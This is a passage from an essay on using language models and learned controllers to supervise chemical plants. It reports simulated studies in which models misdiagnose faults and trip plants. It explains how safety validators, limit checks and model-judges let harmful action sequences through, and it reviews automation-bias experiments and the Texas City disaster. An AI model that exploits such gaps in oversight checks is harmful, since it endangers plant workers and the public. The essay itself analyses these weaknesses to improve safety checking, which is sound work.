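Keeping the plant safe also reduced production. In the dangerous runs, Sonnet-5 fed the reactor about 19 per cent less of one reactant than the engineered control logic did. The reactor's peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa under Sonnet-5 and 2,797 kPa under the engineered logic, both below the trip limit of 3,000 kPa. Alhazmi attributes the lower feed to instructions that put safety ahead of output, and suggests telling the model to restore production once the danger is over.

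The study did not include human operators, so it cannot show whether a language model would do better or worse than a trained crew. Alhazmi notes that an operator's familiarity with a particular plant is most valuable when the plant behaves differently from its model, which a simulation could only partly reproduce.

### Acceptable actions that add up to a trip

Doing nothing was the right response in 60 runs across the four language-model configurations, but the models intervened in 42 of them. In 41 of those 42 runs, the intervention did no serious harm because the plant stayed within its limits. In the remaining run, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a disturbance that would have corrected itself as a combination of faults. It switched on the protective components, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper, a vessel that removes leftover reactants from the product, drained to its lower limit.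 The plant tripped after 16.5 hours, although the reactor pressure had been normal when the model first intervened.

That was one of three trips in 156 runs with a language model. In another, Sonnet-5 at low effort attributed an imbalance in the reactants to a sticking valve and kept adjusting setpoints until the stripper overfilled. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the imbalance correctly and kept the plant running. In the third, GLM-5.2 made the right diagnosis and switched on the right component, but then dropped that diagnosis and corrected for a loss of feed that had not happened, which also overfilled the stripper.

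The validator had accepted every action the plant carried out in these runs. A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a vessel is 60 per cent full, and the plant trips if the vessel empties. The model proposes a change that will lower the level by 3 percentage points an hour. The validator predicts a level of 42 per cent after six hours and accepts. Four hours later the level is 48 per cent, and the model proposes doubling the rate to 6 points an hour. The validator predicts a level of 12 per cent after another six hours and accepts again.

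Four hours later the level is 24 per cent, and the vessel will be empty in another four hours even if the model does nothing more. Alhazmi's validator compares each action with doing nothing. It rejects an action that would cause a trip only if doing nothing would avoid the trip or delay it by more than a tenth of an hour. Each comparison starts after the damage from earlier actions, so an action that leaves the level falling at the same rate would now pass, because doing nothing is no better.

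The validator's simulation also had no information about the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an unsafe action was safe. The validator's rules protected a minimum margin for pressure and temperature but not for levels, and the level in the stripper caused all three trips. Alhazmi proposes checking the whole sequence of actions and its effects as they develop. In the example, a rule that no series of actions may lower the level by more than 30 points would have blocked the second change.

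Alhazmi then repeated the test with Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the validator's simulation and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs each time. In the original runs, the simulation had never rejected an action, and the simpler checks had rejected only three, all at or just beyond a permitted limit. Without the validator, those three actions were carried out as first proposed and did no harm.

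Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the model made the good decisions itself, which seems right for that model in those scenarios. The test gives no evidence that the validator would stop a dangerous action, because Sonnet-5 at high effort never proposed one that the validator needed to stop. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, whose proposals the simpler checks rejected 27 times, so the value of a validator for weaker models has to be judged from other work, such as the comparison of validators in *OperAItor*.

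Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable for such work, but official advice is more cautious. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners warned in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Alhazmi leaves the safety-instrumented system in place and makes no formal claim about the model's reliability as a safety device. But many people would call a model's choices safety decisions if it is used to keep a plant away from a trip.

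### No accident publicly traced to a learned controller

No public investigation appears to have traced a plant accident to a learned controller. Recent reports by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) identify other causes. One covers a furnace explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* explains that someone accidentally opened two valves at once, letting flammable gas flow back into the furnace. The control screen showed three almost identical valves whose labels differed mainly in the last digit. Shell had assigned the task to an engineer who had never done it and had limited knowledge of the process. The company had relied on 11 procedural safeguards instead of setting up available equipment to block the flow.

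Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release* summarises several other investigations, which found problems including missing procedures, poor storage of reactive chemicals and buildings in dangerous places. These cases show that plants have serious accidents without learned controllers, so a fair judgement of the new software has to compare it with how people and conventional systems actually perform.

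The lack of reported accidents is still weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, partly because investigations take time. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reported the CSB's findings on the Monaca explosion more than 15 months after it happened on 4 June 2025. The CSB also investigates only in the United States, so it would not cover an accident at Yokkaichi or Fadhili. If a learned controller causes a trip or spoils a batch without injuring anyone, the event may never appear in a public report.

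Few plants have used such controllers for long, either. Suppose, for illustration, that a conventionally controlled unit has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and that 20 units have each used a learned controller for four years, or 80 years in total. If the learned controllers were as safe as conventional ones, the expected number of accidents would be 0.08, and the chance of having seen none would be about 92 per cent. If they were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be 0.8, and the chance of having seen none would still be about 45 per cent. That chance would rise to about 67 per cent if only half of the accidents became public and were traced to the controller.

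With the same numbers and full reporting, controllers a hundred times as dangerous would have had only about a 0.03 per cent chance of having no accidents on record. An absence of accidents can therefore rule out a disastrous technology fairly quickly, but ruling out one that is several times worse than what it replaces takes far more years of operation.

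## Checking an output without being able to produce it

The second premise of the replacement argument is that someone or something detects a wrong output in time. Detecting a wrong output can take much less knowledge than producing the right one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. If all the outputs of plant software were this easy to check, an operator could supervise the software without knowing how it works.

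An output is checkable if a person or device can find out whether it is correct, accurately enough and early enough to prevent harm, without repeating the work that produced it. Checkability therefore depends on who is checking and what tools they have. Anyone with a working thermometer at the outlet can check an instruction to heat a liquid with 251 kW. A soft sensor's estimate of butane can be checked only when the laboratory reports, some hours later. An operator can also check for less than the original task required, and may be able to tell that a setpoint is safe without knowing whether it is the most economical one.

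Being able to check an output is different from being able to explain it. The steam formula, 95 − s/6, was easy to read but had the wrong sign. The numbers for benzene are unexplained, but a chemist can still test a prediction made from them by measuring the mixture. Being able to check an output is also different from having a good track record, which is a reason to expect the next output to be right before anyone has looked at it.

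### Epistemic opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person ever to know them all. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they involve too many calculations for any person or group to follow.

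Under this definition, the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The heating calculation is opaque to an operator who sees only "251 kW" but not to an engineer who has read the file. The olefins controller, with about 170,000 possible input-output pairs, is probably essentially opaque as a whole.

Humphreys thinks that simulation raises new philosophical problems because computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that it raises few if any. He also mentions in passing an older question that is more useful for a control room: must the user of an instrument know what happens between its input and its output to know that the display is right?

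The spectrometer in Dow's foundry suggests that users often do not need to understand an instrument to check its output. The foundry workers could not follow the spectrometer's electronics, but a laboratory could analyse the same sample chemically and compare the calcium content. This would show whether that reading was correct without explaining how the instrument produced it. Not understanding the instrument matters most when no such comparison is available or when it comes too late.

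### What gets past each check

Plants have several ways to check an output. Each depends on some knowledge, and each lets certain errors through.

| Check | Knowledge it needs | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The range that is safe or physically possible | Any wrong value inside the range |
| Material or energy balance | All flows in and out, and how much the equipment is storing | Errors smaller than the meters' own errors, and errors that cancel |
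| Independent measurement | What the second instrument should read, and whether it works | Errors that affect both instruments |
| Forward simulation | A model of the plant and its present condition, including faults | Harm that the model leaves out or that comes after the simulation ends |
| Second model | How its data and assumptions differ from the first model's | Mistakes that both models make |
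| Past accuracy | Records from comparable conditions | Errors in conditions that the records rarely cover |
| Uncertainty estimate | Which sources of error the estimate includes | Errors from any source it leaves out |

Engineers can build most of these checks into software, so the operator does not need the knowledge in the middle column. But someone must still have that knowledge and keep it up to date.

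Fixed limits are the simplest check. In the simulated plant of *OperAItor*, an operator or a language model may set the reactor temperature anywhere from 325 to 340 K. The limits block a request for 430 K, perhaps a typing error, but allow 339 K even if the right value is 330 K.

Past accuracy can mislead when conditions change. Suppose a model has made 1,000 estimates and 10 were wrong, so it was right 99 per cent of the time. If 50 of the estimates were made during startups and 8 of those were wrong, it was right only 84 per cent of the time during startups. An engineer can discover this from the records, but only by knowing to look at startups separately. If the records include no startups, the engineer cannot use them to calculate how accurate the model is during startups.

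An uncertainty estimate has a similar weakness. In the earlier reaction example, extending a straight line through measurements at 340 K and 350 K gave a forecast rate of 4.7 at 370 K, while the true rate was 9.9. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.05, the standard formula gives the forecast a typical error of about 0.18, and the software could report a range of roughly 4.3 to 5.1. That range correctly allows for measurement error, but it is far below the true rate because the formula is valid only if the rate rises in a straight line.

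A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two formulas fitted to the same records of steam and purity would both have the wrong sign, and an engineer who compared them would find perfect agreement. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's proposed actions are harmful, and a second program checks them. If the second program is unrelated to the first and misses one harmful action in ten, 1 per cent of all proposals are harmful and get through. If it shares the first program's errors and misses eight in ten, 8 per cent do.

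### A balance on acetone

A material balance is a stronger check than a fixed limit because it compares quantities that must agree. The plant in *OperAItor* turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. It receives 100 kmol of isopropanol an hour (a kilomole, or kmol, is a fixed number of molecules) and converts 70 per cent of it. Each molecule that reacts gives one molecule of acetone, so the plant makes 70 kmol of acetone an hour. The column then splits the liquid into a top product, the distillate, and a bottom product. In steady operation, the acetone in the two products must add up to the acetone produced:

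distillate: 73.2 kmol/h × 0.942 = 68.95 kmol/h

bottom product: 26.8 kmol/h × 0.040 = 1.07 kmol/h

total: 70.0 kmol/h

Here 0.942 and 0.040 are the fractions of acetone in each product. The calculation requires no theory of distillation, but it needs an independent figure for the acetone produced. The hydrogen flow provides one, because the reaction makes one molecule of hydrogen for each molecule of acetone. A meter on the hydrogen vent should therefore also read 70 kmol/h.

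Suppose a soft sensor estimates the acetone in the distillate at 0.960 instead of 0.942. The total rises to 71.3 kmol/h, 1.9 per cent too high. Whether anyone notices depends on how accurate the flowmeters are. If the distillate meter can be off by 2 per cent, the engineer cannot tell whether the sensor or the meter is wrong, or whether anything needs attention.

The two errors can also cancel. If the distillate meter reads 71.8 instead of 73.2, the wrong composition gives 71.8 × 0.960 + 1.07, which is 70.0 again. A second balance, on the total liquid, would then show 98.6 kmol/h leaving for every 100 entering, a gap of 1.4 per cent that meters of this quality could also produce.

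Balances therefore reveal large errors but not small ones. If the soft sensor had read 0.80, the total would have been 15 per cent too low, which ordinary meter error could not explain. The small error is harmless while the true fraction is 0.942, because the specification requires only 0.90. But if the true fraction fell to 0.890, the same error would make the sensor read 0.908, and the plant would be making unsaleable product that appeared to meet the specification. At the acetone price assumed in the benchmark, that product would have been worth about $4,900 an hour.

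An energy balance works the same way, with heat in place of acetone. It can reveal different errors because it relies on thermometers as well as flowmeters. Both kinds of balance need an extra term when the plant is not steady:

flow in − flow out = rate at which material builds up inside

During a startup the term on the right may be the most important number in the plant.

### Texas City, 2005

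On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped from a stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The operator at the screen was relying on a wrong output from a conventional control system with no learned model in it.

That output was the liquid level in the tower. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It read 97 per cent when the feed restarted at 9:51 a.m. and 78 per cent at 1:04 p.m., by which time the liquid stood at 158 feet. The transmitter was miscalibrated. Once liquid covered it completely, its reading varied with the liquid's density and fell as the tower warmed up. The operator thought it was normal for the level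 to fall while a tower was heating.

The flow readings contradicted it. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and 4,100 appeared to be leaving. The outflow figure was also wrong, since the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. But even with the flowmeter's error, the readings showed the unit gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour, which would add up to roughly 2,000 barrels in three hours.

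No one calculated the difference between the flow in and the flow out. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens without subtracting one from the other, and the startup procedure did not include that step. After explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended putting material balance summaries on such displays.

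The operator could not have located the liquid by subtraction alone, either. The night shift had already filled the heat exchangers and pipes, but the logbook did not make this clear, and he believed that the liquid had left the tower and was circulating through other equipment. To rule that out, he needed to know how much the rest of the unit could hold and that it was already full.

Several other checks were in place, and each failed in a way that the table would predict:

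- An alarm at 72 per cent went off during the night and stayed on. Operators had exceeded that limit 65 times in the last 19 startups, so it no longer distinguished a dangerous startup from an ordinary one.
- A separate alarm, set at about 78 per cent, never sounded. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling.
- A sight glass would have let someone look at the liquid directly, but it had been too dirty to read for several years.
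- Past experience was reassuring. In 15 of the 19 startups the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range, and none of the earlier ones had ended in disaster.

The silent alarm shows that an important check can require very little knowledge. The alarm was set at 78 per cent, so it should have been sounding when the level reading was 97 per cent. Anyone who knew the setting could have seen that an instrument was faulty, without understanding distillation. But the operators did not know the setting, which did not appear in the procedure, the control data or the training materials.

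Timing also mattered. At 11:16 a.m., almost two hours before the tower overflowed, the liquid stood at 67 feet. The operator began opening the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m., and by 1:04 more liquid was leaving than entering, but this was too late to prevent the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, the tower's contents expanded and began to boil, and the tower overflowed at 1:14.

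The case partly supports replacing operators' understanding with software. A computer could have subtracted the two flows every minute, whereas the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. But the software would have needed an engineer who knew that the balance mattered during startup, and someone would have had to act on the result.

### Five ways to check a language model

*OperAItor*, from Imperial College London, compares several checks on the same plant. Its designers ran the plant through 20 scenarios with one to three faults, such as failed pumps, a leaking vessel, a biased pressure sensor and a loss of cooling. Without intervention, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The designers then tested each of four language models as supervisor. The models could change setpoints, cut the feed or start a spare pump, but could not override the protective system.

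Each model worked with five validation set-ups. In the simplest, the software carried out any validly formed command within the permitted ranges. In the second, another call to the same language model approved or rejected the proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth used fixed checks, which required the model to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard, follow written procedures and stay within its authority. The fifth combined the fixed checks with a simulation.

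| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With validation, the first three models had 5 to 8 plant stops out of 20, down from 18, but they had only 7 without validation. Most of the improvement therefore came from having something that acted on the fault, for instance by starting a spare pump. The validators also had little room to improve on 7, because seven scenarios (four with a loss of cooling and three with a leak) ended in a stop under most set-ups. For the four cooling failures, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits.

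The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, benefited most. The fixed checks cut its stops from 13 to 7, perhaps in part by prompting useful actions rather than blocking dangerous ones. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without a validator, but with the fixed checks it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The paper suggests that filling in the required record, and getting feedback when a record was rejected, steered the model towards a useful command.

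The judge made the same model worse, with 15 stops. It had the same training as the model it was judging, so it may have shared that model's mistakes. It also assessed a written description without calculating what the plant would do. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted. It had 9 stops without validation and 11 with the judge, but only 5 with either the simulation or the fixed checks. Validation seems to matter more when a model is weak or intervenes repeatedly, which fits Alhazmi's finding that a strong model did equally well without a validator.

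A limit check can miss a harmful change, as one run from that earlier round shows. The reflux drum, which collects liquid from the condenser, was leaking. GPT-5 nano, with no validator, lowered the drum's level setpoint. The new value was within the permitted range, but it made the level controller draw more liquid out of the leaking drum. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nothing intervened. With the simulation check, the software instead cut the feed and reduced the demand for reflux, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

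Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so a difference between 5 stops and 7 could be due to chance. Besides the check itself, the set-ups differed in other ways, including how they planned actions and what happened after a rejection.

### When the simulator is the plant

The simulation check relied on an exact copy of the simulated plant, which no real plant could provide. The validator's copy had the same equations and internal state, including any active fault, while the rest of the system had to infer the fault from its symptoms. In a test across the 20 scenarios, the simple diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in only 14. The validator did not need a diagnosis because its copy already contained the leak at its true size.

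The leaking drum shows how much this can matter. Normally 153.2 kmol of liquid an hour enters the drum, of which 80.0 returns to the column and 73.2 leaves as distillate. The leak removes another 100 kmol an hour. The level controller can compensate by drawing less distillate, but even if it draws none, the drum's contents fall by 26.8 kmol an hour. If the drum starts with 28 kmol and the plant stops when about 10.6 kmol remains, the plant will stop after roughly 39 minutes.

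A real plant's simulator would have to work from an estimate of the leak. If the estimate were 60 kmol an hour instead of 100, the simulator would forecast that the controller could reduce the distillate to 13.2 and hold the level steady, with no stop. If the program proposing the actions used the same wrong estimate, the simulator would confirm that program's mistake.

Even an exact copy can miss harm that comes later. After 30 minutes, the drum in the example would still hold 14.6 kmol, so checking only for a stop within that period would not reveal the problem. Other faults in the benchmark take nearly three hours or more to stop the plant. A longer simulation would cover them but would give errors in the model more time to grow.

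The benchmark also paused the simulated plant while the software computed its decision. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds, almost seven minutes, to reach a decision. If the reflux pump fails and there is no intervention, the plant stops in about seven minutes. In a real plant, the protective system could already be shutting everything down when the software produced the right answer.

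### Explanations as a check

The software could also explain its output, so that the operator can look for a flaw in the reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. At Texas City, a message that the level was falling because the tower was warming up would have matched what the operator already believed. A message that 20,000 barrels a day were entering and 4,100 leaving would have given him something to compare with the level reading.

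Experiments on other tasks partly support this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people's decisions with and without written explanations of a program's advice. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When it was wrong, 40.0 per cent overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to accept advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

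That result can still look like a success. If the advice were right 80 per cent of the time, then with the percentages above, people would decide correctly 63.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.2 per cent with them. The score improves because people agree more often with a program that is usually right, although they catch no more of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Assessing a plant's safety means counting separately the cases in which the program is wrong.

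Expertise may not be enough to protect people from a program's wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online volunteers judged tutoring questions. When the program's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more mistakes than people who had no suggestion, whether it was a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. With a label alone, the tutors were wrong in 66 per cent of cases and the volunteers in 75.5 per cent. When the program gave only its reasoning, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

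Other research is more favourable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) acknowledges earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and examines when people will make the effort to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews such work and reports that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. An explanation that takes ten minutes to verify is of little use to a control-room operator who has three minutes to respond.

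The content of the explanation also matters. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking factual claims received an explanation that identified the relevant evidence and described how it supported the program's verdict. They relied on wrong verdicts no more with these explanations than with none. Earlier studies of fact-checking had found that smooth summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. *Show me the evidence* warns that selected evidence could mislead people too. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared explanations with retrieved passages, gives a similar warning in its subtitle, "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong".

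People may check an answer better if they do part of the check before seeing it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The study found no such imbalance when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

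A control room could try something similar by asking the operator to compare the flows in and out before the screen shows an estimated level. That would make the operator's judgement more like an independent measurement. However, none of these experiments used plant operators. Volunteers who judge one question after another know that each one needs an answer, whereas an operator may watch correct outputs for months before a wrong one appears.

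## Following advice that is wrong

An operator who has watched correct outputs for months may no longer expect a wrong one. Researchers can reproduce this on a small scale in a laboratory by giving people an aid that is right every time until it makes one error, then counting how many follow the wrong advice. This tests the second premise of the replacement argument in the case where the operator has to detect the wrong output.

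### Bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Following an automated recommendation that is wrong is a commission error. An operator makes this error by heating oil with 251 kW because the screen shows that figure, which is right only for water. Missing a problem because the automated system did not report it is an omission error. Texas City is nearly a pure example, because a faulty alarm did not sound and the operator took this as confirmation that the level was falling.

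Two habits can lead to these errors. Complacency means monitoring or checking the automation too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A person who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the instruments shows both. But someone who looks at every instrument and still follows the recommendation can show automation bias without any obvious complacency.

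A commission error does not prove that the person was biased. Trust in an aid is reasonable when it reflects how reliable the aid is in the present conditions and how much harm its errors would do. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, a sensible person will sometimes follow its wrong advice, because the effort of checking all 100 outputs may outweigh the harm from the one error. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much checking is enough before they can call someone complacent. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology set one by working out which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis, then recording which of those readings people opened.

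### Eighteen right diagnoses and a wrong one

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The simulation, AutoCAMS, automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, much as regulatory loops do in a plant. When a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve or a failed sensor, an alarm comes on and the student has to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the student controls the affected part by hand.

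Tank levels, flows and trend graphs stay hidden until the student clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew which evidence each student had opened. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to confirm or reject a diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, the student also had to change something in the system and watch the effect.

Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42, in three groups of 14, had an aid that displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm. One version of the aid did only that, a second also listed the actions to take, and a third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the system and had passed a test on it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned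 them to check its diagnoses.

Over two hours the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. It also gave one wrong diagnosis, near the end, and 18 of the 42 students followed it:

| Group | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on confirmation | 5 of 14 (36%) |

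Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the fault correctly, so the fault itself was not hard. If the aid had made no difference, a gap this large between the unaided and the aided students would arise by chance only about once in 80 experiments. The differences among the three aided groups are small enough to be due to chance.

The aid helped the rest of the time. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed almost 100 per cent of the other faults, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group, and were better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits. Students with the most automated version acted on a diagnosis fastest, even though all three versions displayed the same diagnoses.

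### Looking without seeing

A failure to check may explain why seven of the 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, since each had left out at least one of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and followed it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues compared how long the students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who later caught its mistake spent about as long as those who later missed it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down, and the others went on at their usual pace. This does not show that the others would have caught it by looking longer. The extra time may be a result of noticing the mistake, since a student who notices that a flow does not fit the diagnosis will naturally keep looking at it.

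A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated version of the aid, tested the explanation more directly. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had shown. This time only 11 students followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it.

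Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. The researchers compare the failure to looking without seeing. Five people are too few to show how common this is, and some of them may have reconstructed the readings from the decision they had just made. But in both experiments, roughly half or more of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

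Operators may therefore not use the measurements available to them, so designers cannot rely on availability alone to limit the harm from a wrong output. At Texas City, the operator could have called up both the flow into the tower and the flow out. Requiring operators to open the readings before they accept a recommendation would not solve the problem either, because 11 of the 18 students had fully complied with such a rule, and an auditor checking their clicks would have found nothing wrong.

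The students also checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when a check needed only two readings, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system. Most of the difference came from the students whose aid carried out the actions for them. These students still opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, which are the steps most like the work the aid had taken over.

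### When following the aid is the better bet

The 18 students had some reason to follow the aid's advice. While they had the aid, it was right on 18 of 19 faults, or 95 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided students. A student who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the readings would have made one mistake in 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 for a typical unaided student.

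This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary misdiagnosis costs 1 unit and that a mistake on the fault that the aid gets wrong costs K units. Unaided students made mistakes on about 9 per cent of the 18 ordinary faults and on 7 per cent of the special one, so

cost of following every time = K

cost of diagnosing by hand = 18 × 0.09 + 0.07 × K

The two are equal when K is about 1.7. When K is larger, diagnosing by hand gives the lower average loss. The aided students instead used the aid but also checked it, and 43 per cent of them failed to notice that its diagnosis was wrong. If they made no other mistakes, which is nearly true, their average loss was 0.43 × K.

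| Way of working | Cost if K = 1 | Cost if K = 10 | Cost if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid every time | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Diagnose every fault by hand | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Use the aid as the 42 students did | 0.4 | 4.3 | 43 |

When all mistakes are equally bad, the students' way of working is the best of the three, and a company that judged the aid by its average accuracy would be right to buy it. Once the special mistake is more than about 4.5 times as bad as an ordinary one, the students would do better without the aid.

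Following the aid becomes a worse choice than diagnosing by hand when the aid tends to be wrong on the faults that matter most. A high cost is not enough by itself. Suppose one of the 19 faults costs 100 units to get wrong and the others cost 1, and the expensive fault is equally likely to be any of them. Someone who always follows the aid makes one mistake, so the expected cost is 118 ÷ 19, or about 6.2. Someone who diagnoses by hand makes about 1.7 mistakes, with an expected cost of about 10.5.

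In a process plant, a model's worst errors often come when the plant is close to a limit. The straight line fitted to reaction rates, for example, was badly wrong only at the temperatures where the reactor could run away. An aid that behaves like this will build up an excellent record while the plant is far from its limits and a mistake would hardly matter.

The students knew only that the aid had not yet been wrong, not that it would be right 18 times in 19. A record without errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because 18 correct diagnoses in a row are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an aid that is wrong up to 15 per cent of the time.

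None of this excuses a student for skipping a check that takes a few seconds. If a check always works, it pays whenever

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

If an aid is wrong once in 19 times and a mistake costs 100 units, a check is worth making if it costs less than about 5.3 units. If the aid improves until it is wrong once in 10,000 times, that limit falls to 0.01 units, and an operator with other work to do might reasonably stop checking. Making the aid more reliable reduces the number of wrong outputs but also removes the operator's reason to look for the rest. If a single mistake could destroy the plant, the check may still be worth making, but the operator will not learn this from daily experience.

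### Training people on failures

Because the warning in these experiments did not work well enough, the Berlin group tried letting people see the aid fail. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on an earlier version of AutoCAMS. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also did not report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter pointed out any fault that a student missed. The other students trained with an aid that never failed.

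In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Failure of the aid | Errors by students who had only a warning | Errors by students who had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| First unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

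Seeing the aid miss faults during training made the students much better at noticing the first unreported fault. They also looked at more readings while no alarm was on. By the second unreported fault the groups differed little, because the students who had only had a warning had now seen a failure themselves. They seem to have learned as much from that one failure as the other group did from the training. In a real plant, though, such a failure might ruin a batch or a vessel.

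The training had no effect on commission errors. About three-quarters of both groups accepted the wrong diagnosis, and both had checked an average of only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults. The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. Thorough checking therefore largely protected students, but learning that the alarm could fail did not lead them to check the diagnoses more thoroughly.

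Bahner and colleagues also describe the opposite experiment, published in 2006 by members of the same group, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. The students then checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. In the 88-student experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of those 44, 2 followed a second wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44, who had not received one earlier.

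Students who had seen the early failure rated the aid as less trustworthy afterwards, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for their trust to return to its starting level. They kept checking more thoroughly even after their trust recovered. They checked 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who had not seen a failure. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it.

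These groups were small, and the 2008 percentages come from about a dozen people in each group. In all three studies, however, people learned to watch for the kind of failure they had seen. This is partly sensible, because an aid can have a poor alarm and an excellent diagnostic program. But it limits what training can do, because instructors can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of. An operator who has practised with silent alarms and wrong diagnoses may still accept a correct diagnosis followed by a harmful setpoint.

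### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

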